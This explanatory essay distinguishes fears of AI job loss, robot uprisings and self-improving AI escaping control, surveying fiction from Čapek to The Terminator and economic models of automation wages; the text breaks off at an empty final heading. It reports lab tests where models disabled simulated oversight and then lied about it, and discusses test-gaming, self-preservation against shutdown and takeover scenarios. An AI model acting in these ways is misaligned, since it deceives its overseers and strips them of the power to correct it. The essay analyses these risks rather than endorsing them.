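# How fears of job loss, robot uprisings and self-improving AI differ

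## Three worries about AI and what each assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do tasks which normally require human intelligence. Some people expect AI to take their jobs. Others imagine machines that turn against their makers. Still others, including people at the companies that build AI, fear that AI systems will start to build better AI systems and that humans will lose control of the process. These are separate claims, and a person can consistently hold any one of them while rejecting the other two. Headlines, opinion polls and open letters often treat them as degrees of a single fear, with unemployment at the mild end and extinction at the other.

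Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines do paid tasks that people used to do. How much of it AI will cause depends on more than what AI can do. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI that substitutes for workers, AI that makes them more productive and AI that creates new tasks for them. Some economists expect modest effects, while others expect wages and employment to fall a long way if AI comes to outperform people at nearly everything. They disagree partly about whether AI will ever do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Neither view requires assuming that machines have goals of their own.

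In the story of a robot uprising, machines, usually with bodies, revolt against the people who made them, as they do in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot". The story assumes that machines come to want their makers gone, that they have bodies or control things that do, and that they can win a fight.

### Self-improvement and loss of control

The worry about self-improving AI joins two ideas, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, and writers use its vocabulary loosely. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Such a machine is now called a superintelligence,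 meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in which recursive self-improvement speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability in a short time.

Self-improvement covers more than one program rewriting its own code, which is what many readers imagine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both that case and an AI building a new system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a research process that includes AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory full of human staff can therefore be part of the loop. Such laboratories now practise AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The products that matter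 most here are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

Automating AI R&D need not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that people often conflate the two. Between them they place self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest model, growth accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If it raises the rate by less, because good ideas become harder to find, growth fizzles out, and that could happen even in a laboratory with no human researchers left. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence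 Explosions* (2026) uses the term for exponential growth, in which capabilities stay finite at any given time. The worry does not depend on the stricter definition, because a large enough jump in capabilities in a short enough time would be sufficient cause for it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems that matter to their future. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which rules out ordinary failures such as a chatbot giving an unwanted answer. In their account, severe scenarios require an AI that has the capabilities to undermine human control, tends to use them that way, and has been given the access and opportunity by people.

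In these arguments, the propensity usually comes from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. It had learned a rule that fit all its training but that nobody had meant to teach.

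Experts disagree about what such a mismatch could lead to in a far more capable system. Some find human extinction plausible, which would make loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. A closely related idea is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

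In their usual versions, the three worries differ on almost every point that matters to someone deciding what to do about them:

| Worry | What the AI must be able to do | Must its aims conflict with ours? | Does it need a body? | Who suffers, and how | How fast | Can people undo the harm? | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Do paid tasks well and cheaply enough for employers to prefer it | No | Not for office work; yes for most manual work | Workers, through lost jobs and lower pay | Gradually, as firms adopt it | Largely, through new work, retraining and income support, though not for every worker | Employers, legislatures, tax and welfare authorities |
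| Robot uprising | Plan and win a violent conflict with people | Yes, to the point of hostility | Yes, in the usual story | Everyone, through violence | Suddenly | Only if people win | Armed forces, and whoever builds and arms the machines |
| Self-improving AI beyond control | Do AI research with little human help, and outpace or evade its overseers | A mismatch is enough; hatred is unnecessary | No | Potentially everyone, through losing the power to correct AI; at worst, extinction | In dispute: from a sudden leap to years | Rapid improvement, yes, while people can still pause it; lost control, at extreme cost or never | AI companies and governments, before the event |

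### One program, three outcomes

Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's report *When AI builds itself*. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing the code themselves.

Suppose an insurance company buys a program of this kind. The program does what the managers ask and the code it writes works, so they soon find that twenty programmers can do what two hundred did, and they dismiss the rest. The managers could switch the program off at any time, but they don't want to. Better control over the AI would change nothing for the people who lost their jobs, because the AI was under control all along. Whether the dismissed programmers find other work at a similar wage is a question for economics.

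In the film version, the same program comes to resent its owners, seizes a factory, builds a robot army and attacks the head office. This uprising requires both a grudge and a supply of robots, which the insurance company's program lacked.

Now suppose the managers of an AI company set the program to build its own successor. It writes training code, runs experiments and proposes changes, and human engineers check each change before it goes in. The successor works faster and proposes more changes. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. Anthropic already has Claude check proposed changes for defects, and found in a retrospective test that automated review of this kind would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This helps, but it is some way from replacing people who understand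 what they are approving.

The managers can now either hold the program to the pace of its reviewers or let the reviewers approve changes they have not understood. Conitzer thinks the second option is a real danger even where people formally approve every step, because they may let the process continue when the AI argues that it is safe. He compares their position to that of a judge who must decide on bail and sees that an opaque AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman one about its even more capable successor. An early version that has learned to satisfy its tests without serving their purpose may build that flaw into the next version, along with more skill at satisfying tests. By the time anyone notices, the company may be unable to correct the system, even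 if it was never hostile to them.

### Why one worry does not imply another

If every employer did what the insurance company did, the result could be mass unemployment and a social disaster, even if all the machines did as they were told. An AI system could also escape its operators' control in an economy with full employment, since it would only need the right access to the right computers.

Humans could lose control of AI without robots or hatred being involved. The abilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control include an AI system's ability to deceive, persuade, evade oversight and copy itself to other machines, all of which software can do without a body. They define these abilities by the system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that it is conscious. *Should humans control autonomous AI?*, a 2026 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, makes the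 same point about today's frontier models, which need neither consciousness nor human-like intent to break a goal into tasks, choose actions and use outside resources. A successful robot uprising would be only one form of loss of control.

AI can improve itself while people keep control of it. Anthropic sketches three futures in which progress stalls, AI does most of AI development while people set the research directions and judge the results, or AI fully builds its successors. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic considers the second the most likely. Anthropic is not a neutral source on whether it will stay in control of its own product, but the scenario is coherent, which is enough to show that self-improvement does not logically entail loss of control. Loss of control does not require self-improvement either. None of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues give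 for it depends on who built the AI, although they note that automating AI research could bring about such scenarios faster.

The worries are still related in practice. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers has automated a well-paid job, so a single advance in capability can strengthen the case for worrying about both job loss and self-improving AI. But evidence for one worry doesn't necessarily support every part of another.

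### Rapid improvement and lost control are separate claims

The same caution applies within the worry about self-improving AI, which combines a claim about speed with one about control. Much of the confusion comes from the term "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues find that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, while Anthropic reserves the term for AI that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense has been happening for a long time and is no cause for alarm, but Anthropic says the kind it describes has not happened yet.

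Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, rests on this distinction. The author thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical oversight, and he supports laws against it. But he regards using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice in the field, and fears that alarm about AI taking control is producing policies that punish that practice. One can accept the distinction and still dispute his view of the policies. Conitzer's bail example shows a difficult case between the two, in which people are formally in charge but understand less and less of what they approve. To have useful control, reviewers must understand enough to refuse approval, have time to do so, and have the power to enforce their refusal.

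Evidence tends to bear on either the speed of AI progress or human control over it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR credited 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", and that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff could stop or correct what they are building. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests of control, in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Those results would be just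 as troubling if AI progress were slow.

The faster each version of an AI system follows the last, the less time people have to find its faults. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's statement, reported by Scientific American, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that society and alignment research (the work of preventing misalignment) can keep up.

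### Misuse by people

People often confuse these three worries with a fourth, that people will use AI to do harm. When a fraudster clones a voice, or a hacker has an AI search for weak points in a hospital's network, the danger comes from a person who has full control of the tool. Bengio and colleagues treat this malicious use as a separate category. They place loss of control among malfunctions, and effects on jobs among what they call systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes society. The categories can overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control. Keeping control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Anthropic warns of authoritarian surveillance of whole populations in its middle scenario, where people still direct the research.

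Many harms from AI misuse are already happening, and some people have already lost work to AI. The distraction argument, which is based on these present harms, is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention or resources away from them. This is a claim about priorities, so it could be true even if catastrophe were likely.

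## The robot uprising in fiction and the press

Stories about violent artificial beings are far older than computers. In the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic of the third century BC, a bronze giant called Talos patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) calls him the first "killer robot". Talos endangers only outsiders, but in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) the creature is a danger to its maker too. Victor Frankenstein refuses to build it a mate because he fears the pair might start a race that threatens human existence. Machines later took over the creature's role, although in one of the first texts to cast them as humanity's successors, they do not revolt.

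### Butler's machines and Čapek's robots

The English writer Samuel Butler was living in New Zealand when he got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wrote several pieces for a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, and signed the one of 13 June 1863 "Cellarius". In that letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals, and that people were therefore creating their own successors.

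Butler imagined machines free of jealousy and greed, and expected them to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. They would be kind because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought it would be a very long time before they could reproduce by themselves. The letter's only call to arms is addressed to humans, whom Butler urged to destroy every machine at once. He added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. He was at least half joking, but he had described something close to gradual disempowerment. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people bans machinery to prevent this. The mathematician Alan Turing had *Erewhon* in mind in 1951 when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

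The robot revolt entered fiction with Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, whose robots take their name from a Slavonic word for forced labour. A factory makes them from synthetic living matter rather than metal, and Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) notes that Čapek later insisted on calling them biological machines.

Much of the first act is about the price of labour. A robot that cost ten thousand dollars fifteen years earlier now sells for a hundred and fifty and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. One robot replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, the business manager, expects factories that don't buy robots to go under. Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin, the general manager, agrees but doesn't think it will matter, because he expects that in ten years robots will produce so much that goods will cost practically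 nothing and nobody will be poor.

Ten years later the workers have fought back and lost. Domin's wife, Helena, recalls that workmen in America smashed the robots, that people armed the robots against the workmen, and that governments then turned robots into soldiers. People have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers keep ordering robots. By the time the robots' own organisation orders them to kill all mankind, people have already armed and trained them, and robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

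The modern robot thus entered fiction with two of the three fears, job loss and uprising. In the play, human decisions connect them, because humans chose to arm robots against the people they had replaced. Using robots as cheap labour did not require this.

The characters argue about the cause while the robots surround the house. Dr. Gall, the company's physiologist, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more like humans. Helena had asked him to, hoping that robots who resembled people would not hate them. Busman calculates that one robot in every million was altered and dismisses this as insignificant. He blames the sheer number of robots, which the company built because customers wanted them. Alquist blames everyone in the room for putting profit and progress first. After George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed the play publicly in London,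 Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Seton Hill University's online guide to the play.

The fear of self-improving AI is missing from Čapek's play. His robots cannot even make more robots, because Helena has burned the formula. A year after their victory, eight million of them have died, and the survivors are begging Alquist, the last human, to rediscover the formula.

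### From Asimov's laws to *The Matrix*

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, gave his robots three built-in laws. They must not injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. They must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must preserve themselves unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov used the laws as plot devices, and many of his stories are about how they conflict or have unexpected results, though people sometimes treat them as a proposal for making AI safe. In Jack Williamson's bleaker *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm stop people from doing anything risky and alter the minds of those who are unhappy about it.

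Several famous films also have machines that turn on people without hating them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, a computer with no body apart from the spaceship it controls, kills most of the crew after concluding that their plan to disconnect it endangers the mission. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer built to prevent war does so by joining forces with its Soviet counterpart and ruling the world under threat of nuclear missiles.

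*The Terminator* (1984) is the film most people have in mind when they talk about a robot uprising. A military computer network called Skynet decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid machines to hunt the survivors. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won, and they draw energy from human bodies while keeping people's minds occupied with a simulated world. The familiar picture of an evil robot with a gun fits Skynet's humanoid machines fairly well but describes HAL and Colossus poorly.

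### What researchers have found in AI stories

In their 2019 paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the recurring themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope for a life free of work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. The hope that AI will fulfil our desires goes with the fear that people will no longer need each other, and the hope for power over others goes with the fear of an AI uprising.

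Job loss and revolt therefore belong to different pairs, although Čapek put them in one play. Self-improvement has no pair of its own. Control matters in all four pairs, because the difference between each hope and its fear is largely whether people stay in charge. A scheme like this organizes themes, but it doesn't measure how often each one appears in the news or what audiences come to believe.

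In *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, summarises a review it conducted with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the review, Western stories mostly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often shows a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. If this is right, the uprising story is partly a Western habit and not simply how people react to the idea of an intelligent machine. But the Royal Society drew its findings from discussions at four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018, so the contrast rests on participants' judgement and not on a count of films.

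Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI systems as if they had human minds. Everyday grammar may add to the habit, since a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the role of a speaker. The researchers note that even experts talk this way. Their paper is a conceptual review of other people's work and doesn't measure how much of the habit comes from films.

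### Three misconceptions in one headline

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, has tried to distinguish its own concern about AI from the robot uprisings in films. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, it gives the example of a headline in which Stephen Hawking warns that the "rise of robots" may be disastrous. Such articles usually come with a picture of an armed robot, and the institute says they contain up to three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

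The institute argues that consciousness is irrelevant to the danger, because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. A machine can have goals in the relevant sense without any inner life, as a heat-seeking missile does. It also doesn't have to be evil to do harm, just as people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam don't have to hate ants. In the institute's view, we should worry about a very competent system whose goals differ from ours. With only an internet connection, it might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people to do its physical work without their knowing whom they served.

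Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, made much the same correction in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He thought an advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or turn malicious, but might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all the resources it could get for some other purpose.

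The Future of Life Institute gives no count of robot headlines, so its claim about the typical article is an impression, but examples are not hard to find. The World Economic Forum illustrated Muehlhauser's article with the hand of a humanoid robot at a switchboard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a case for concern that has nothing to do with robot bodies, and the magazine IEEE Spectrum illustrated it with a robot hand holding a human skull.

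Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Muehlhauser's institute, had objected to films as a starting point in a 2007 essay on what he called generalising from fictional evidence. People kept bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in response to his subject. He argued that an author decides what happens in a story, so its events are no evidence about what would happen in reality, however vividly we remember them. Saying that the film is only a place to begin doesn't solve the problem, because someone who begins there will spend the conversation adjusting the film's scenario and may never consider possibilities that no screenwriter thought of.

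This seems right as far as evidence goes, but it also counts against dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film, since resemblance to *The Terminator* does not make an event less likely. Fiction also has uses other than as evidence, and the philosopher Huw Price has defended it as a way to imagine how wide the range of possible futures is.

### Is the new worry the old plot?

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, thinks the corrected version is still a fantasy. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he attributes the fear to two mistakes. The first is confusing intelligence with motivation. Humans want to dominate rivals because natural selection made them that way, but engineers could just as well design a machine that wants to serve. The second is treating intelligence as a substance that can solve any problem in large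 enough amounts, when knowledge comes from slow testing against the world, one domain at a time.

Pinker argues that once evil robots had come to seem kitschy, the people who warn of catastrophe changed the story from Frankenstein to King Midas. In the new version, we give an AI a goal, such as making paper clips, and it obeys so literally that it destroys us. He calls this self-refuting because it requires humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its instructions meant. He considers job loss a real but more mundane problem that won't arrive very quickly.

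The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a similar objection. Russell quotes him as arguing that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would understand the problems it was causing them.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answers Brooks by distinguishing understanding from caring. A machine may know that its plan causes trouble for people, but if its objective leaves out the things they value, it has no reason to count that trouble against the plan. Russell gives a related answer to Pinker's point about motivation, which is that nobody has to build in a wish to survive or to acquire resources, because survival and resources help with almost any objective. A machine can't finish its task if it is switched off, so a capable enough machine will take steps to stay on. As for testing, Pinker has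 argued elsewhere that the safety culture of advanced societies will deal with serious risks from AI. Russell replies that a safety culture consists of people who point out how things could go wrong, as he is doing.

I find Russell's reply to the charge of smuggled-in human psychology convincing, with one condition.

It assumes a machine that pursues an objective so persistently that being switched off would count as failure, and whether a given AI system does so is a question for experiments. Pinker's evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2018 that each AI system was an "idiot savant" and that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. General-purpose models now write most of Anthropic's code. Some models have also disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, and even if they did so under provocation, they are closer to HAL than anything Pinker had to consider.

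Posters on AI safety forums make the opposite objection, that researchers are too quick to disown *The Terminator*. Apart from the time travel and the metal skeletons, the film is about people who hand control of weapons to a computer that then treats them as a threat. Many safety researchers fear an AI that resists its operators and could kill everyone. Telling the public that this fear is "nothing like *The Terminator*" may make the danger sound milder than the speaker believes it is. The Future of Life Institute's reading list includes an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario that the institute describes as more plausible than the film's.

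The forum posters and the institute are comparing different parts of the film. The posters are right about the outcome and the resistance to human control, and the institute is right that a listener who pictures the humanoid killers will look for the wrong warning signs.

### Motive, body, speed and war

*2001* and *Colossus* give their machines more plausible motives than stories of hatred or revenge do, because an AI could come into conflict with people who get in the way of its task. Films mislead when a machine turns murderous as soon as it becomes self-aware, since self-awareness alone is no reason to attack anyone.

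The humanoid body is mostly a distraction, though an understandable one. Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017) describes a British survey from the same year in which people tended to see more risk in AI with a physical form. Software can do damage without a body, but it still depends on the physical world. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a design for a better chip would still need a factory, energy, materials from around the world and time to make it. Robots would matter here less as soldiers than as workers who could keep the power stations and chip factories running without people. Armed robots are dangerous even without a revolt, since they can kill on human orders, and governments have discussed treaties on autonomous weapons because of that danger.

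Writers have disagreed from the start about how fast a machine takeover would happen. Butler imagined it taking ages and Čapek decades, while Skynet decides in a moment. The sudden version makes the worry seem to depend on an overnight leap in AI, but Muehlhauser denied that it does. He favoured starting research early because he expected the safety work to take decades, and he thought advanced AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected.

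The films are least reliable in how they depict the war. *The Terminator* has a human resistance because the plot requires one, an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good story bias". An AI that could plan better than its opponents would have little reason to fight them for years with humanoid soldiers when it could use something like an engineered disease. Some scholars therefore expect any real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly. People might stop a weak system as easily as Dave disables HAL with a screwdriver, but they might have no chance against a much stronger one.

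Čapek's robots win quickly but doom themselves, because they kill the only people who know how to make more of them. Most later films leave out this problem. An AI that relied on human miners, engineers and chip makers would face it too, and would do better to keep cooperating for as long as it needed them. Because machines depended on people, Butler hoped they would treat people kindly, but he also saw that people were working to end that dependence.

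## Economic models of job loss from automation

In Čapek's play R.U.R., Alquist objects that robots will put every worker out of a job, and Domin answers that goods will soon cost practically nothing. Economists had begun the same argument a century earlier.

### Ricardo, Keynes and the fixed amount of work

The English economist David Ricardo changed his mind about labour-saving machines in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had long believed that they were good for everyone, apart from the inconvenience of moving from one trade to another. If stocking makers could make four times as many stockings and customers wanted only twice as many, some of the makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else. There would always be something else to make because, as Adam Smith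 had observed, a person can eat only so much, but the desire for buildings, clothes and furniture has no obvious limit.

In a chapter added to the third edition in 1821, Ricardo withdrew this opinion as it applied to workers. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for a year's labour. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of food and other necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages, less than half of what he paid before, so many of his workers lose their jobs. His profit need not fall, so he has no reason to avoid the change. Ricardo had assumed that whatever raised the income of owners also raised the total product on which workers depended.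 He now thought that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

He still didn't want to discourage machines. He thought that inventions arrived gradually in practice, and that cheaper goods would let owners save more and eventually hire more people. He also thought a country that held machinery back would only drive its capital abroad. And he assumed that people would always have to build and operate the machines.

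In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes gave the name "technological unemployment" to the job loss that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He blamed the gloom of the time on "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes", and thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort within his own lifetime. Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from the unemployment that slumps cause.

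Economists often answer fears of job loss from automation by saying that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. They call the opposite belief the lump-of-labour fallacy. If machines make shirts cheaper, customers have money left for other things, and somebody has to produce those. The historical evidence so far supports the economists. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett grants that two centuries of automation have brought higher average wages and no lasting mass unemployment, but he expects advanced AI to break this pattern.

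The argument that automation creates new work is a good reply to anyone who subtracts the tasks machines have taken from a fixed total. It does not establish what the new work will pay, or whether a person or a machine will do it.

### The task model

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) approaches those questions by dividing production into tasks instead of jobs. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of their related work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the example of a shirt company that has to decide whether people, software or industrial robots should do the design, knitting, accounting and sales.

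Suppose a shirt company buys knitting robots. The knitters have to compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the robots also make shirts cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand rises for people in tasks that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect, and it pushes wages up. The company may also take on new kinds of work that people have to handle, such as orders for made-to-measure shirts. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider such new tasks a stronger counterweight to automation than the productivity effect, because they tend to raise the share of income that goes to workers.

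In a simple version of the model, every task accounts for the same share of spending. If machines do a share I of the tasks, people do the remaining 1 − I and earn that fraction of output. With total output Y and L workers, the average wage is:

**wage = (1 − I) × Y/L**

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 a year and machines do 30% of the tasks, so the average wage is $70,000. Machines then take over another 10% of the tasks, raising I from 0.3 to 0.4. If output per worker stayed the same, the average wage would fall to $60,000. To keep it at $70,000, output per worker would have to rise by about 17% (0.7/0.6), to roughly $116,700. A 10% rise would bring the average wage to only $66,000, while a 25% rise would bring it to $75,000. If new tasks for people lowered I to 0.35, output per worker would need to be less than 8% above its original level to keep the wage at $70,000.

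Workers therefore lose most from a machine that costs only slightly less than their labor. It displaces as many people as a much more productive machine would, but adds little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn that firms may automate too much and neglect other ways to raise productivity, and that workers may lack the skills for the new tasks.

Labour's share of income in this formula is simply 1 − I. It falls from 70% to 60% when I rises to 0.4, even if wages go up. The closer I gets to 1, the harder it becomes for growth to make up for each further step:

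| Share of tasks automated | Labour's share afterwards | Rise in output per worker needed to keep wages level |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 40% | 60% | 17% |
| From 60% to 70% | 30% | 33% |
| From 80% to 90% | 10% | 100% |
| From 90% to 99% | 1% | 900% |

When I reaches 1, the formula gives a wage of zero no matter how large output is, because it assumes that people work only at tasks machines don't do. But someone who has run out of such tasks can still offer to do a machine's task for less than the machine costs, so under full automation the wage depends on the price of machines.

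### Wages when AI can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the economy during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can handle rises exponentially. They also assume that the tasks complement each other, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. While machines make most things abundant, the few tasks that still need people limit total output, and people can charge a lot for doing them. Eventually so many workers crowd into so few tasks that labour is no longer scarce.

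One example economy has ten units of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) for each unit of labour. Wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks. When machines do around 83%, wages begin a fall of about 85%. Workers in that economy who judged automation by its record would have thought well of it until shortly before the fall, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the last two centuries as a guide to automation's future effects.

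Investment can delay or prevent the plunge in wages, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise at roughly the same rate. When machines take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last version, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Automation that goes too fast can therefore lower wages even if it is never complete, according to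 the overview of these scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

Korinek and Suh use "collapse" to mean that the wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. With the values they chose, this is a little over a third of the starting wage. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The outcome depends largely on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, and they assume a limit in some scenarios and no limit in others.

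Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may still do some supplementary work without AI, because compute is more valuable elsewhere. In either kind of work, nobody can earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them.

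Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing faster than the human workforce. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. All the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and in the very long run the figure might reach 10⁵⁴.

Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) reported this more strongly, as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo adds that such work may offer continuity but not rising wages. Jobs that remain because they aren't worth the computing resources to automate are unlikely to pay well.

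In the model, total wages still end up no lower than they were before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. They would earn their old wages there. If they were more productive there than in the AGI economy, an efficient market would already have moved them, so their work must be worth at least as much where they are. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some workers' wages could still fall sharply.

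Wages hold up in Restrepo's argument but collapse in Korinek and Suh's model mainly because the two differ in what workers had to begin with. Restrepo assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources, and compares the AGI economy with one in which people produce everything without compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages under full automation are the same as they would be with no automation. Workers lose the extra value that other people's machines used to give their labour. Present-day workers depend on a great deal of capital that they don't own, so Korinek and Suh's starting point seems more realistic.

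Restrepo accepts that a zone without AGI would have to compete for other scarce resources, such as land. He replies that AGI could help expand the supply, and that wages and the income from these resources would still rise combined. A worker who rents could still be worse off, because the gains may go to landowners.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) stress that his predictions are about a world with both AGI and abundant compute. The effects on workers during the transition depend on which arrives first. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but firms still need better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task, and people whose skills have no other use take an abrupt pay cut. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

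### Work for everyone at wages nobody can live on

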